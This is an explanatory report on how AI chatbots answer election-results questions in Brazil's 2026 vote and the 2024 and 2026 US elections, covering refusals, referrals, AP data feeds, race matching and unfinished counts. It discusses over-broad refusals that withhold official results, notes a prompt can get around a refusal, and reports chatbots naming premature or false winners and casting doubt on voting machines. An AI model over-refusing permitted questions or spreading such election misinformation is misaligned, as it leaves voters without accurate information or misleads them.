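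The reported rule is harder to apply in the three weeks between the rounds. If a user asked on 10 October who had won the first round, ChatGPT could answer with the official percentages. But using the same percentages to say who was the stronger candidate could become an argument for voting for Flávio Bolsonaro. A cautious developer might block both answers because both rank the candidates. Blocking the first would withhold an official result, which the reported rule does not seem to require.

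In April, a month after the court adopted the resolution, the Observatório IA nas Eleições, a project of two Brazilian research groups, gave the same 14 prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, DeepSeek and Meta AI. When asked for the best candidate on subjects such as the economy or public security, most of the chatbots produced ranked lists. Meta AI sometimes avoided a direct ranking but changed the order of the names in later answers.

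By September the court seemed satisfied. Its unit for countering disinformation told prosecutors that AI tools had shown "extremely responsible behavior" when users asked for recommendations, according to The Brazilian Report's *Chatbots refuse to pick a candidate for Brazilian voters* (2026). The companies may have improved their products since April. But The Brazilian Report also described a new study of eight chatbots that cast doubt on the court's assessment, and noted that the right prompt could still get around a refusal. Panho (2026), in *Ferramentas de IA sugerem candidatos e podem influenciar decisão do eleitor*, reported similar findings from 18,360 answers by six tools, including ChatGPT. Nascimento (2026), in *Cinco testes para chatbots eleitorais em 2026*, complained that Brazil had a rule but no public tests of whether chatbots followed it.

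Caparroz (2026), in *IAs não dizem em quem votar, mas quase sempre citam Lula primeiro*, reported on a study by the Fundação Getulio Vargas, a Brazilian university. Chatbots that mentioned both main candidates named Lula first in 98.7 per cent of answers, which Caparroz said was not a sign of political preference. When a chatbot reports results, however, readers may assume that the candidate named first is leading, and on 4 October Lula was not. A model that named Lula first and listed the larger percentage first would also have swapped the two candidates' vote shares.

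### What chatbots say about the voting machines

Between 24 June and 1 July, well before the first vote, the international campaign group Eko put the same 25 questions about Brazilian elections to four chatbots, posing as a right-wing, a progressive and a neutral voter. The questions covered voting rules, candidates, conspiracy theories and election news. Lopes (2026) reported in *Chatbots erram sobre eleições e chegam a sugerir candidatos, diz estudo* that 24 per cent of Meta AI's answers were wholly or partly wrong, compared with 12 per cent each for ChatGPT and Grok and 8 per cent for Gemini.

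These differences are small in absolute terms. With 25 questions and three profiles, each chatbot gave 75 answers, so 12 per cent is nine wrong answers and 8 per cent is six. The study supports the claim that errors were common, but it is not enough to firmly rank ChatGPT below Gemini. It also took place months before voting began.

InternetLab, a Brazilian research centre, found that generative AI tools' responses to requests about the 2026 elections had reinforced distrust in the electoral system, according to Mori (2026) in *Plataformas de IA generativa têm reforçado desconfiança no sistema eleitoral, diz estudo*. Four days later, The Brazilian Report wrote that the eight chatbots in its study got most election facts right but still cast doubt on the voting machines. The two articles may describe the same research, so they may not be independent evidence.

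That combination of accurate facts and unwarranted doubt could persist even with live vote counts. AP's data can correct a wrong percentage, but it doesn't change what a language model has learned about voting machines. A user who asks whether Lula really won might get the exact TSE total followed by a vague remark that some people question the machines. The remark would be true, but it could leave the user doubting the result for no stated reason.

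A better answer would explain how parties can use the printed reports to check the court's addition, and that the reports cannot show how a machine recorded an individual vote. ChatGPT could also send the user to the TSE, which launched its own AI assistant, ChatVote, in September (Peduzzi, 2026, *TSE cria ferramenta de IA para acesso a informações sobre eleições*). Some users who distrust the court will not accept its assistant as a neutral source, so the printed reports are stronger evidence for them. If the user asks why Flávio Bolsonaro rejected the 2026 result, the answer should start with the extended voting hours, the reason he gave.

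## Whether a chatbot should refuse, refer or answer

A chatbot's provider has to decide whether the chatbot should answer results questions, which are questions about who is winning, who has won or how many votes officials have counted. The chatbot can refuse to answer, or it can give a referral, which sends the user to another source without stating the result. If it has a results feed, it can show the figures in a fixed display that ordinary software fills in. The language model can also write an answer in its own words, using the feed, a web search or both.

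Suppose that late on election night, a user asks who won a Senate race. Candidate A has 520,000 votes, Candidate B has 480,000, AP expects 1.25 million votes in total, and nobody has called the race.

| Response | What the user might see |
|---|---|
| Refusal | I can't help with questions about elections. |
| Referral | Please check AP's results page for this race. |
| Fixed display | A 520,000, B 480,000. 80% of expected vote counted. No winner declared. |
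| Written answer | Nobody has won yet. A leads by 40,000 votes, but about 250,000 are still uncounted, and B would overtake A by winning more than 58 per cent of them. |

The written answer is the most helpful because it corrects the user's assumption that somebody has won. But the model could just as easily have written "A won", a mistake that a refusal or a referral would prevent.

### The case for and against each response

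A chatbot that refuses to answer cannot misstate a result, and in 2024 companies had good reason to value that. For *Seeking Reliable Election Information* (2024), AI Democracy Projects asked five leading models about wearing a MAGA hat, which signals support for Donald Trump, to vote in Texas. None correctly answered that the state bans campaign clothing at polling places. That August, five secretaries of state, who oversee elections in their states, complained that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, had given false information about ballot deadlines. They wanted it to send users with election questions elsewhere, and the social network X changed the chatbot, according to ABC News' *Social platform X edits AI chatbot* (2024).

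Those mistakes concerned voting rules, which a model can learn in training, unlike a live count. Without a results feed or web search, a chatbot can respond honestly to a question about results only by refusing or referring the user to another source.

A broad refusal also blocks answers the chatbot would have got right. Reuters Institute's *Grok's responses to questions on the German elections were mostly accurate* noted that Gemini, Google's chatbot, rarely produced any response on elections. Grok might be less accurate during a live count, when an article published twenty minutes ago can already be wrong, but it could still safely answer questions such as when the polls close or who won ten years ago.

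According to Bernard (2026), in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*, OpenAI and Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, both count refusing to discuss certain political topics against a model when they test it for political bias. Bernard doubted that refusing is a sign of bias. That doubt seems justified for questions about election results, since a chatbot that refuses everyone favours no party.

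A referral has most of the safety of a refusal and also tells the user where to look. It needs no licence and works in any country with a reliable source of results. A link to AP's page for the race is more useful than a suggestion to "check AP", which leaves the user to find the page themselves.

A provider that wants its chatbot to refer voters every time also has to build the referral in, because models do not reliably make one unprompted. The States United Democracy Center (2026) found that AI platforms directed voters to their state's official election website less than half the time.

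Fixed displays and scripted answers are older than ChatGPT. For the 2018 midterms, Amazon used AP data so its voice assistant, Alexa, could answer questions such as who was winning in a given state. Two years later, Google, Microsoft and AT&T were also taking AP's results, according to Axios' *AP to call elections for Alexa and other Big Tech channels* (2020). AP designed its data to cover cases such as "not enough results in yet" and "too close to call". Brian Scanlon, AP's director of election services, said technology companies had to ask what was too close to call and also "How do you program to that?"

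A voice assistant may have no screen, so it has to give results in spoken sentences. A programmer can write these in advance, with gaps for the names and numbers, and set the software to say "has won" only when the feed contains a race call. A chatbot could use the same templates, which work like a fixed display but in words. They avoid the wording errors a model can make, and a developer can test every possible sentence before election night.

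Templates and displays cover only the questions their designers foresaw. Scanlon gave the example of a user who asks how many votes AP expects to be counted that night. AP had always had such data but had not always published it, because it was writing for people who wanted race calls. A display is even less help to a user who asks why a lead has shrunk.

A model can answer both questions in the user's own language and respond to follow-up questions, but it can also make errors that a good feed would not prevent. In November 2025 Grok told a user on X, "I believe Donald Trump won the 2020 election", and cited supposed irregularities, according to Holyrood's *Elon Musk's Grok AI chatbot falsely claims Trump won*. States had certified Joe Biden's victory almost five years earlier. A feed of the 2026 counts would not have covered the 2020 election, so a provider that lets its model write about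 elections also has to deal with what the model learned in training.

### Election night in November 2024

The 2024 presidential election was an early test of these choices, because the main chatbots handled the same night differently.

*Perplexity bets big on AI search during the election* (Goldman, 2024), published in *Fortune* at 4:31 p.m. Eastern time on Election Day 2024, compared several chatbots. No state had finished voting, so the article could test only how they handled election questions in general. Gemini replied, "I can't help with responses on elections and political figures right now", and suggested Google Search.

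ChatGPT Search, which OpenAI had launched the week before, was less consistent. When Goldman asked about recent polling results, it warned that it might not have the latest updates and suggested checking AP, Reuters or the local election authority. Goldman then asked, "How are polls doing in US swing states around the election?" ChatGPT gave an overview of the polls and named only Business Insider as a source for the specific figures.

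OpenAI had announced referrals for questions about election results, but neither of these questions was about votes. The first probably triggered a referral because it contained "results" or something similar, while the second did not trigger one. If so, the filter could also have missed a real question about results that was worded unusually. Developers should therefore test many phrasings of each question, including misspelt ones and ones that never mention an election.

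OpenAI later reported that about 2 million ChatGPT replies on Election Day and the following day had contained such a referral. Demand for results was therefore large, even when ChatGPT did not provide them. OpenAI did not report how many results questions ChatGPT received, so the share that got a referral is unknown. The number of users who followed the advice is also unknown, which makes it hard to judge how well the policy worked. The figure counts replies rather than users, so one person who asked five times may account for five of them.

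The caution was brief, as most chatbots would name the winner once the result was known, according to heise online's *Perplexity accompanies the US election, ChatGPT and Co. refused a statement*. Brown, in *A Valuable AI Startup's Election Gamble*, called Google's and OpenAI's choices safe and suggested that both companies feared their chatbots' mistakes would spread misinformation.

#### Perplexity's election hub

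Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, chose to answer election questions. On 1 November 2024 it opened an election hub that used data from AP and Democracy Works. It promised live state and national updates on the presidential, Senate and House races, starting on Election Day, according to Slashdot's *Perplexity Will Show Live US Election Results Despite AI Accuracy Warnings* (2024), which reproduced an Ars Technica report. The hub showed these data beside text written by a language model, according to *Voter's Helper*.

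Reporters found the structured parts more reliable than the text. Goldman looked up local ballots for several zip codes and found no errors in the one for her area of New Jersey. But when she followed a suggested question about battleground states, Perplexity put Kamala Harris ahead of Trump in Arizona by 49 to 45 per cent, although most polls had Harris slightly behind. The answer relied partly on the Indian newspaper *Hindustan Times*. A spokeswoman told Goldman that Perplexity aimed to use at least seven or eight sources for each election question, but its list of battleground states and their electoral votes cited only that newspaper. The Verge's *Perplexity debuts an AI-powered election information hub* (2024) also reported errors in the hub's generated summaries of candidates.

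Once votes came in, the hub's coverage largely matched that of traditional news outlets, according to Slashdot's *The Other Election Night Winner* (2024), a summary of a TechCrunch report. TechCrunch found minor problems with how the hub displayed data and occasional inaccuracies in its analysis of individual states.

The difference between the two probably came from their sources. AP's feed gave the maps one figure for each candidate, while the model had to choose among web pages of uneven quality and then put what it found into words. Perplexity's Arizona mistake concerned an opinion poll, for which it had no such feed. The mistake is good evidence of weak sourcing but little evidence of how accurately a model would repeat a vote count from AP.

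#### Grok's early winners

Grok also answered, apparently without a results feed. Inside Telecom's *Musk's Grok Chatbot Spreads US Election Results Misinformation* (2024) reports that when TechCrunch asked Grok on election night in 2024 who had won in key battleground states, it named Trump as the winner in Ohio and North Carolina before the count was complete. Its answer on Ohio cited "web searches and social media posts" as the basis.

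Such an answer can be right before the count is complete, because AP often calls a state long before officials have counted every ballot. The test is whether a news organisation had called Ohio when Grok replied, and "Tuesday evening" is too vague to settle that. Grok's stated sources are the stronger ground for criticism, because social media on election night is full of predictions, premature celebrations and posts about earlier elections, none of which is a race call.

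Trump later won both states. A tester who checked Grok's answers against the final results a week later would have marked them correct, even if Grok had given them before anyone could know who had won. Tests of chatbots' answers about election results therefore need to record the exact time of each answer and which races had been called by then.

The 2024 evidence comes from a few reporters who each asked a few questions, so it can't be used to estimate any chatbot's error rate. Election night was also a fairly easy test because AP declared Trump the winner early the next morning. Companies whose chatbots refused to answer or referred users elsewhere had to do so for the presidential race for only a few hours. In 2020, AP took four days to declare a winner. Refusing for that long would have frustrated users much more, and a chatbot that guessed could have given wrong answers for much longer.

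### Why OpenAI moved to live counts

By May 2026 OpenAI had decided that ChatGPT would show AP's counts itself. One main reason it gave was that people were already asking ChatGPT practical questions about elections, including what was happening in a developing news event and where to find official results. The other was that the company had improved ChatGPT's answers on elections and breaking news since 2024, partly through web search with links to sources.

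The first reason supports helping people who ask, but a referral also helps someone looking for official results. The second is more important because it concerns whether ChatGPT can handle election results. In November 2024 its search engine was days old, which probably made OpenAI more cautious. By 2026 the company had far more experience with it. But OpenAI's announcement included no test of ChatGPT on partial counts or race calls, so outsiders have to take the improvement on trust.

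OpenAI did not say that its referrals had failed or mention competition, although competition may have played a part. Goldman had predicted in 2024 that if Perplexity won users' trust, it could bring OpenAI and Google "off the sidelines". Both companies later added AP's counts to their chatbots, but they could have done so even without Perplexity as their models improved.

Under the new policy, ChatGPT still refers users to other sites, because it links to sources when it searches the web. It can show a vote count and direct the user to a page with more detail, which is usually better than doing only one.

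### What other companies did in 2026

In *How we're supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections*, Richardson (2026), Google's head of trust and safety, announced on 9 September that Google would also bring AP's real-time results to Search and the Gemini app. Search included AI Mode, its conversational version, and AI Overviews, the generated summaries above ordinary search results. In June, Bernard had found that Gemini and AI Mode already answered election questions, while Google's default search still left out AI-generated text. Richardson described the new features as "interactive tools", which suggests a fixed display inside the chatbot, though a model could still write text around it.

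On the day of Google's announcement, Democracy Works' *Continuing Our Partnership with Google for the 2026 Midterm Elections* (2026) described election information as available in Search but not yet in the Gemini app, where it was due "soon".

Anthropic began the year relying on web search. *An update on our election safeguards* (Anthropic, April 2026) explained that Claude could find election results online. Anthropic also planned a banner that would send users with questions about registration or polling places to TurboVote, a service run by Democracy Works.

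Anthropic tested whether Claude would search the web when it needed to. It wrote more than 200 questions about the midterms, each in three versions, on subjects such as candidates, voting procedures and key races. Opus 4.7 searched for 92 per cent of them and Sonnet 4.6 for 95 per cent. An answer given without a search could not contain a current count on election night, though a plain question about who is winning might trigger a search more reliably than Anthropic's mixture did. The test measured only whether Claude searched, and a model that searches can still use an old article.

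In October Anthropic announced that Claude would include live results, according to The News International's *Anthropic to add official US voting information to Claude ahead of midterms* (2026). Within six months it had moved from relying on searches to promising a dedicated source of results. Demand may have justified the work, since more than 5 per cent of American conversations on Claude's website and app on Election Day were specifically about elections or voting, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). That figure includes people asking how to vote or what a candidate stood for, so the share asking about results was smaller.

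There is less evidence on other companies, and much of it dates from June. Bernard found that Perplexity's hub was inactive then, but that is weak evidence of its plans for November, because the 2024 version had opened only four days before the election. Microsoft had published no election policy for the new cycle. It had shown AP's results in its Bing search engine in 2020, updating them every minute, but it is unclear whether its chatbot, Copilot, or Amazon's Alexa used such data in 2026.

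xAI had no clear election policy, according to Bernard, who also cited a report that Grok would happily endorse candidates. A missing policy does not mean that Grok handled results badly. It does mean that users and testers had no stated standard to hold it to, while OpenAI had at least promised live counts from a named source after the polls closed.

### AP's name beside text AP did not write

One objection to live answers is that a licensed feed lends AP's authority to sentences AP never saw. When AP announced the OpenAI agreement, it called its count the "undisputed standard" for American elections, and its election chief, David Scott, said that people turn to AP when they need information they can trust. AP earned that reputation through reporters, clerks and analysts who check each other's work, but none of them checks what ChatGPT writes for a single user. If ChatGPT attributes a false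 winner to AP, the user has good reason to believe it, probably more than if ChatGPT had named no source.

AP's customers have had considerable freedom in how they present its data. In 2020, according to Axios, technology companies decided how to use the results and wrote their own software to do it. OpenAI's contract may be stricter, but AP can hardly review millions of replies in advance.

Experience with another supplier of election information supports the objection. Schaul and Duncan (2026) reported in *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* that the data partnerships of OpenAI and Anthropic "did not prevent significant errors". ChatGPT listed a nonexistent Senate race in Missouri. The *Washington Post*, which ran the test, asked for full guides to local ballots, a much harder task than repeating a vote count. Users who had heard that ChatGPT now had official voting information could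 still have assumed that the guide was based on it. Similarly, they might assume that AP vouches for ChatGPT's explanation of a result when AP supplied only the numbers.

ChatGPT was the worst of four chatbots at crediting the news outlets it drew on, according to a Nieman Lab analysis described in The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (May 2026). The AP feed makes it easier for ChatGPT to credit AP for the count, but could also lead it to credit AP for claims from other sites.

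One argument for live answers is that a referral leaves people to search for results on less reliable pages. This argument is weaker for major American races, because a user who searches on Google will probably see AP's figures at the top of the page, in a display that no language model wrote. It is stronger for local races, whose results are harder to find, and for people who want an explanation in a language that few American news sites use.

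The case for using AP's data is stronger still if people keep asking the chatbot instead of leaving. In a survey that Schaul and Duncan cited, two in five Americans said they had used AI to look up election information. A chatbot without a feed may answer from a web search, and the *Post* traced many of the chatbot's errors to websites with false information that appeared to be AI-generated. A feed is a clear improvement on that, so the case for it is strongest when the alternative is a web search and weakest when the alternative is a direct link to AP.

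The objection is about the wording around the numbers, so a provider can meet much of it while keeping the feed. It can show AP's counts in a fixed display with AP's name on it and keep the model's explanation visibly separate, without AP's name. It can also stop the model from writing that anyone has won unless the feed contains a race call or the model can link to a published one. This makes some replies stiffer, and a user who wants a quick sentence may find the display clumsy, but it keeps AP's name off claims AP did not make.

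Refusals and referrals are still appropriate in some cases. If the polls are open, the chatbot can say that there are no results yet and give the closing time. If the feed fails, it should link to AP's page for the race, or to the TSE's in Brazil, rather than answer from whatever it finds online.

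## Matching a question to the right race and the latest figures

Before ChatGPT can show a vote count, it has to work out which race the user is asking about. OpenAI has not explained how ChatGPT does this. The closest evidence is OpenAI's general documentation on search: the developer guide *Web search* and two help pages, *Searching the web with ChatGPT* and *ChatGPT search for Enterprise and Edu*. The guide is for developers building their own products on OpenAI's models, so ChatGPT may work differently.

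### From the question to the figure

| Step | What any such system must do | What OpenAI has documented |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise the question | Notice that the user wants a current result | In the developer tools, the model chooses whether to search |
| Identify the race | Settle the country, office, district and date | ChatGPT search rewrites questions as narrower queries and uses the user's general location |
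| Choose a source | Use the results feed where it covers the race, and web search elsewhere | ChatGPT search uses specialised data providers as well as the web |
| Fetch the record | Get the latest figures for that race | ChatGPT shows AP's live counts after polls close |
| Show the source and time | Name AP and give the time of its last update | Developers who display web results must show clickable links |

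In the developer tools, the model chooses whether to search unless the developer requires it to. If ChatGPT chooses in the same way whether to look up AP's counts, it can fail to recognize a question about results and then answer from its training data. A system should look up the counts whenever a message might concern a current election, because an unnecessary lookup takes only a little time.

Rewriting the question can make a vague request precise, but it can also add a mistake. A developer's test log, *ChatGPT-interpreted vs Raw*, records a search, apparently from March 2026, in which OpenAI's search tool included the year 2023 in its query for the "latest developments" in European AI regulation. The same mistake in an election query would return a complete, official result from the wrong year. The tests used older models, and newer ones may do better.

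To find the right record, the system needs at least the date, place, office, seat and type of election. The place alone is not enough. Democracy Works, which supplies ChatGPT's voting information, gives every election in its data a standard label for the area that is voting, such as Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, but several elections can share one label. Two towns in the same state can also share a name, which is one reason some labels include the county, according to an older Democracy Works guide.

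ChatGPT estimates a user's general location from their IP address. In November 2024, the developer Simon Willison posted a screenshot in which the word "weather" produced a forecast for Half Moon Bay, California. An estimate that accurate would usually be enough to choose the right Senate race, but not the right House race, because one city can contain several districts. Perplexity's 2024 election hub asked for a ZIP code, according to *Voter's Helper*, but a ZIP code can also span more than one district.

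Users can also share their precise location with ChatGPT, The Keyword reported. This is their phone's location, which may be far from the address where they are registered to vote, so a student at college or someone travelling for work could get results for the wrong race. Google's voter lookup tool requires the registered address.

### "Who won the Senate race?"

A user in Missouri might ask this question on the morning of 4 November 2026. Missouri had no U.S. Senate election that year. Each state's two senators serve six-year terms that end in different years, so every state has some general elections without a regular Senate race.

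The user might want to know which party won control of the U.S. Senate. CBS News' *2026 midterm election results* (2026) reports that Democrats won both the Senate and the House. The user might have heard about a race elsewhere, perhaps in North Carolina or South Carolina, where Democrats gained seats according to NPR's *Democrats win big in midterm elections* (2026). The question could also be about the Missouri Senate, the upper house of the state legislature, which had half its seats up for election, or the user might vote in another state.

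A web search for the Missouri Senate result might return the 2024 race, which Josh Hawley won, and the model could present that two-year-old result as current.

A good reply would correct the assumption, give the national result and ask one question: "Missouri had no U.S. Senate race this year. Nationally, Democrats won control of the Senate. Did you mean a race in another state, or one for the Missouri Senate?" Because the reply names Missouri, a user who votes elsewhere can see that it is about the wrong state and say so.

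To reply like this, the software needs a full list of the races. It may receive no numbers because a race does not exist, because the race has no votes yet, or because the connection is broken, and it has to tell these cases apart. A results service needs an equivalent of "no upcoming ballots", which Democracy Club's British lookup service for voters treats as a normal outcome of a postcode search.

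### Special elections, shared names and small towns

A developer can't rely on the six-year cycle alone to work out which states have Senate races. For 2026, it would give the right answer for Missouri but the wrong one for Ohio and Florida. Neither had a regular Senate election that year, but both held special elections to fill the seats that JD Vance and Marco Rubio had given up during their terms.

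A state can hold two Senate races at once. Georgia held two Senate run-offs on 5 January 2021, one of them for a special election, so a question about "the Georgia Senate race" could refer to either. In Brazil, each state elected two senators in 2026, so the answer to who won a state's Senate race needs two names.

Google has a rule for a similar problem in presidential primaries. If a party holds two contests in the same state, Google shows the first one until the day before the second. A chatbot could use such a rule and also tell the user which contest it chose. For instance, if a user asked on 10 October about Brazil's presidential election, the chatbot could include the words "in the first round" in its answer.

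Candidates can share names too. Duncan and Schaul (2026) report in *How an obscure website became a force in America's election information machine* that The Ballot Brief, an election website that relies heavily on AI, merged two California candidates named Robert Garcia into one profile. A chatbot that looked up "Robert Garcia" in AP's data and took the first match could report one man's votes as the other's. It should also check the office and district and, if more than one candidate still fits, ask the user which one they mean.

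Small local races may have no Associated Press count. The AP promised OpenAI local results only for major American cities, whereas Democracy Works covers elections in jurisdictions of more than 5,000 people. For a town of 20,000, ChatGPT might therefore have information about the mayoral election but no results. It could search for the county's results page and credit the county, or link to the local election office if it finds nothing. It should not give results from the mayoral race in the nearest big city instead.

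### Choosing between the feed and web search

OpenAI has not published the rule ChatGPT uses to choose between AP's counts and the web. Its developer guide lists labels for live sports, weather and finance feeds, but none for elections. The guide mentions a model that OpenAI shut down on 23 October 2026, so the company was still updating the guide around the time of the midterms. The lack of an elections label suggests that outside developers did not receive AP's counts through the search tool, but it is weak evidence about ChatGPT itself.

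For a vote count, any such system should try the feed first, because a search may return several articles published at different times of the evening. The developer guide also describes a setting that limits searches to stored pages, which would make search useless for a live count.

A licensing agreement with AP also does not guarantee that a web search will find AP's latest page. The Next Web cited a test in which ChatGPT Search failed completely in 57 per cent of cases, even though the test included articles from publishers with licensing deals.

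Search is better for questions that can't be answered with numbers, such as why a county has stopped counting or whether a candidate has asked for a recount. Some replies need both sources, and the software has to keep their figures separate. If the feed gives candidate A 520,000 votes and an article from an hour earlier gives candidate B 410,000, combining them would show a lead that never existed.

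Developers can restrict OpenAI's search tool to up to 100 websites. That is enough for AP and every state's election office, but not for all of the roughly 3,100 counties. A local race would need a different list, chosen after the system had identified the county.

The reply should then name the source of each figure and give the time and time zone of AP's last update to the race. The time ChatGPT wrote the reply is not enough, because a new reply can contain old figures. The weather forecast Willison posted is a reasonable model because it included the place, the time and a link.

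### Follow-up questions

A user who has just seen Georgia's Senate count might ask "And in Texas?" or "Is that final?", neither of which mentions an election. A system that evaluates each message separately may not look anything up, or may answer "Is that final?" from figures it showed twenty minutes earlier.

To avoid this, the system can store the last race discussed, use it to fill in what the new message leaves out, and fetch the record again. "And in Texas?" then becomes a request for the Texas Senate race on the same date, and "Is that final?" becomes a new request for Georgia's count and any race call.

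ChatGPT can also make mistakes when it carries over the race from an earlier question. If the user then asks "What about the governor?", it should keep the state and change the office. If the user asks "Who won last time?", it should change the date, and the feed may no longer be the right source. Testers can find these errors only by trying whole conversations, including ones that switch to another state and back.

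It is unclear whether ChatGPT handles follow-up questions this way. OpenAI says on its help page that ChatGPT search can send further, more specific queries after reviewing the first results, but this describes how search handles a single question.

### The Washington Post's test of voter guides

The *Washington Post*'s October 2026 test of voter guides is the most relevant public evidence on whether chatbots can find the right race, but it covered the races and candidates on people's ballots, not election results.

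The *Post* worked with the data firm Promptwatch to test chatbots from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Perplexity. The prompt began "Make me a voters guide for November 2026 that lists every race", asked what the candidates said about the biggest issues, and ended with a home address. The *Post* used an address in every American county.

The analysis covered more than 3,000 guides, but it is unclear how many came from each chatbot. If all six had produced a guide for each of the 3,100 counties, there would have been about 18,600.

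Schaul and Duncan reported that 48 per cent of the chatbots' guides named no congressional district. Of the guides that did name one, 22 per cent had the wrong district. Of all the guides, then, about 41 per cent had the right district and 11 per cent had the wrong one.

*ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) presented the 48 per cent as an error rate. A guide without a district is incomplete, but it doesn't send the voter to the wrong House race. Claude and Amazon's Alexa+ each gave the wrong district for more than one address in five. ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI Mode were wrong least often, but only because they usually named no district, so ChatGPT's low error rate isn't evidence that it matched addresses to districts well.

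#### Why the test matters for results

To answer "Who won my House race?", the chatbot has to identify the user's district. If it picks the wrong one, it will report the wrong race even if the feed is perfect. The candidates, votes and credit to AP will all be genuine, so the user may have no reason to suspect a mistake.

The *Post*'s percentages do not directly apply to such questions. Its prompt included a full address. Most people asking about results would probably leave that out, which would make their district harder to find. But many users name a state or a candidate, which makes their questions easier to answer.

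Claude listed Curt Meier and Ana Cordova as candidates for the U.S. Senate in Wyoming, but Meier was running for state treasurer and Cordova for superintendent of public instruction. Software could detect this error by checking the names against AP's record of the Senate race, which would not contain either one.

In Maryland, AI Mode placed an address from the 4th District in the 5th. It also listed Representative Steny Hoyer as facing a Republican challenger, although Hoyer had announced his retirement in January. AP's data could correct the candidates in the 5th District, but only the address could show that the user lived in the 4th.

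#### Where the wrong information came from

The website myvotega.com was one of the apparently AI-generated sites behind these errors. ChatGPT cited it for an address in Burke County, Georgia, which the site had placed in the wrong congressional district. Kevin Cronin, who runs the site, called it a "small beta site" and corrected the mistake.

The Ballot Brief had a much wider influence. ChatGPT cited it in 22 per cent of its answers and Microsoft's Copilot in 75 per cent. Copilot also repeated the site's claim that Senator Jon Husted had supported a bill that passed before he took office. After the *Post* shared its findings with OpenAI, the share of ChatGPT's answers citing the site fell to 4 per cent in a second round of tests. Claude, by contrast, relied on established non-profit guides in the first round but often linked to the Ballot Brief in the second.

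ChatGPT also had trouble reaching Ballotpedia, an established election site with about 90 staff, because the site's faulty security settings were blocking it. Ballotpedia has since fixed them. The AI-generated sites may have ranked highly partly because this better source was missing. A chatbot that relies on web search for local results could have the same problem if a county's website blocks it on election night.

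#### How the companies replied

Amazon told the *Post* that Alexa was designed to use established sources such as AP and Ballotpedia, not AI-generated databases. It said it had found the cause of the errors and paused Alexa's voter guides. Microsoft said it was looking into the results. Google said its systems automatically check AI Mode's claims against trusted data, but that check evidently failed in the Maryland case.

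OpenAI and Anthropic pointed to their work with Democracy Works. OpenAI added that it fixes problems when it learns of them and that ChatGPT search shows its sources so that users can judge those sources. Perplexity declined to comment. The *Post* noted that after it contacted the makers of ChatGPT and Alexa, both seemed to handle requests for voter guides differently.

The chatbots usually warned that a guide might be wrong or directed voters to an official tool, but often only after hundreds of words of confident text. ChatGPT and Claude also added a link to a trusted partner below many election answers. Jevin West, a co-founder of the University of Washington's Center for an Informed Public, thought the link was a step in the right direction but that warnings had limited effect.

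### What the Democracy Works data can add

The *Post*'s test is weak evidence about ChatGPT's Democracy Works integration. The *Post* began testing in September, before OpenAI announced that the integration was live on 20 October. A second round of testing came later, but its published findings mostly concern which websites the chatbots cited.

The integration may not have been meant to solve this problem. OpenAI describes it as a source of information about registration, deadlines, voting locations and other requirements, with links to official sites. Democracy Works' *Elections API* also offers details of contests, candidates and ballot measures. Developers have been able to search for upcoming elections by address since 2024, according to Democracy Works' *Comprehensive Data for Thousands of Elections*. OpenAI has not said whether ChatGPT uses either feature.

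An address search would be particularly useful in 2026, because Texas, California and several other states had redrawn their congressional maps since the previous election. Older web pages, and models trained on them, could match a voter to a district using the old boundaries. Democracy Works (2026) promises to update its data when a state changes its map. It takes the data mainly from official sources and checks dates, deadlines and rules twice.

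Democracy Works does not list vote counts among its data, so it could help ChatGPT find a race but not report the result. A developer could use a voter's address to find their contests in the Democracy Works data, then request the matching race from AP. AP and Democracy Works may label the same race differently, so the developer would have to build a table that links the two sets of labels and check it before Election Day. If one entry were wrong, ChatGPT could spend all night giving everyone who asked about one district the results of another.

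## Describing a count that is not finished

After ChatGPT finds the right race and the latest figures, it still has to describe an unfinished count. A reply can mislead the user about who is likely to win even if every number in it is correct, because the ballots counted so far are rarely representative of all the ballots.

Suppose 1,000,000 people vote in a state, 600,000 at polling places and 400,000 by post, and officials count the polling-place ballots first. Candidate A wins those by 54 to 46 per cent, but Candidate B wins the postal ballots by 60 to 40. At the end of election night, A leads by 324,000 votes to 276,000. Once officials have counted the postal ballots, B wins by 516,000 to 484,000. A's early lead was real, but it came only from votes cast in person.

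### Why leads shift after election night

In 2020, Pennsylvania did not let officials open postal ballots before Election Day. Donald Trump led there by several hundred thousand votes the next morning, and Joe Biden won the state by about 80,000. Arizona counted many early ballots first, which gave Biden a large early lead that later shrank to about 10,500 votes.

Edward Foley, a law professor at Ohio State University, named the Democratic gains in late-counted votes the "blue shift" in 2013, after comparing early returns with certified results in past presidential elections. Arizona shows why a chatbot should treat the shift as a tendency rather than a rule. A state's counting order and each party's use of postal voting can change between elections.

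Geography has a similar effect, as it did in Brazil. A small rural county may finish counting within hours, while a big city has far more ballots to process. But some cities publish all their early votes as soon as the polls close, which can put the Democrat ahead at first.

Late ballots can also widen a lead. In Alaska's 2026 Senate race, Democrat Mary Peltola led Republican Senator Dan Sullivan by about 2,500 votes on 10 November, with an estimated 76 per cent of the vote counted, according to *More than a dozen key races remain too early to call* (Baker, 2026). A week later, with 99 per cent counted, she led by 12,458, based on the totals in *Mary Peltola wins Alaska Senate election in final Democratic flip* (Hanson, 2026). If AP's turnout estimate stayed about the same, Peltola won the ballots counted that week by roughly 15 percentage points, and the earlier ones by about 1.

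### What share the trailing candidate needs

A little arithmetic shows how secure a lead is. Suppose A leads B by L votes and R votes remain. If B wins a share p of the remaining votes, A wins the rest, and B gains pR − (1 − p)R, or (2p − 1)R, on A. B overtakes A if that gain is larger than L, which means that

p > 1/2 + L/(2R)

In the example above, A led by 54 to 46 per cent after 600,000 votes, so L is 48,000. With 1,000,000 votes expected, 400,000 remain, and B needs more than 56 per cent of them. B won 60 per cent of the postal ballots, which was enough to overtake A.

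The answer depends on the expected vote, which is only an estimate.

| Expected total | Votes remaining | Share B needs |
|---|---|---|
| 900,000 | 300,000 | 58% |
| 1,000,000 | 400,000 | 56% |
| 1,100,000 | 500,000 | 54.8% |

At this stage, a 10 per cent error in the expected total changes the answer by only a point or two. Late in a close count, a smaller error matters much more. If officials have counted 950,000 votes and A leads by 5,000, a total of 1,000,000 means B needs 55 per cent of the remaining 50,000 votes. If the total is 960,000, B needs 75 per cent of the remaining 10,000.

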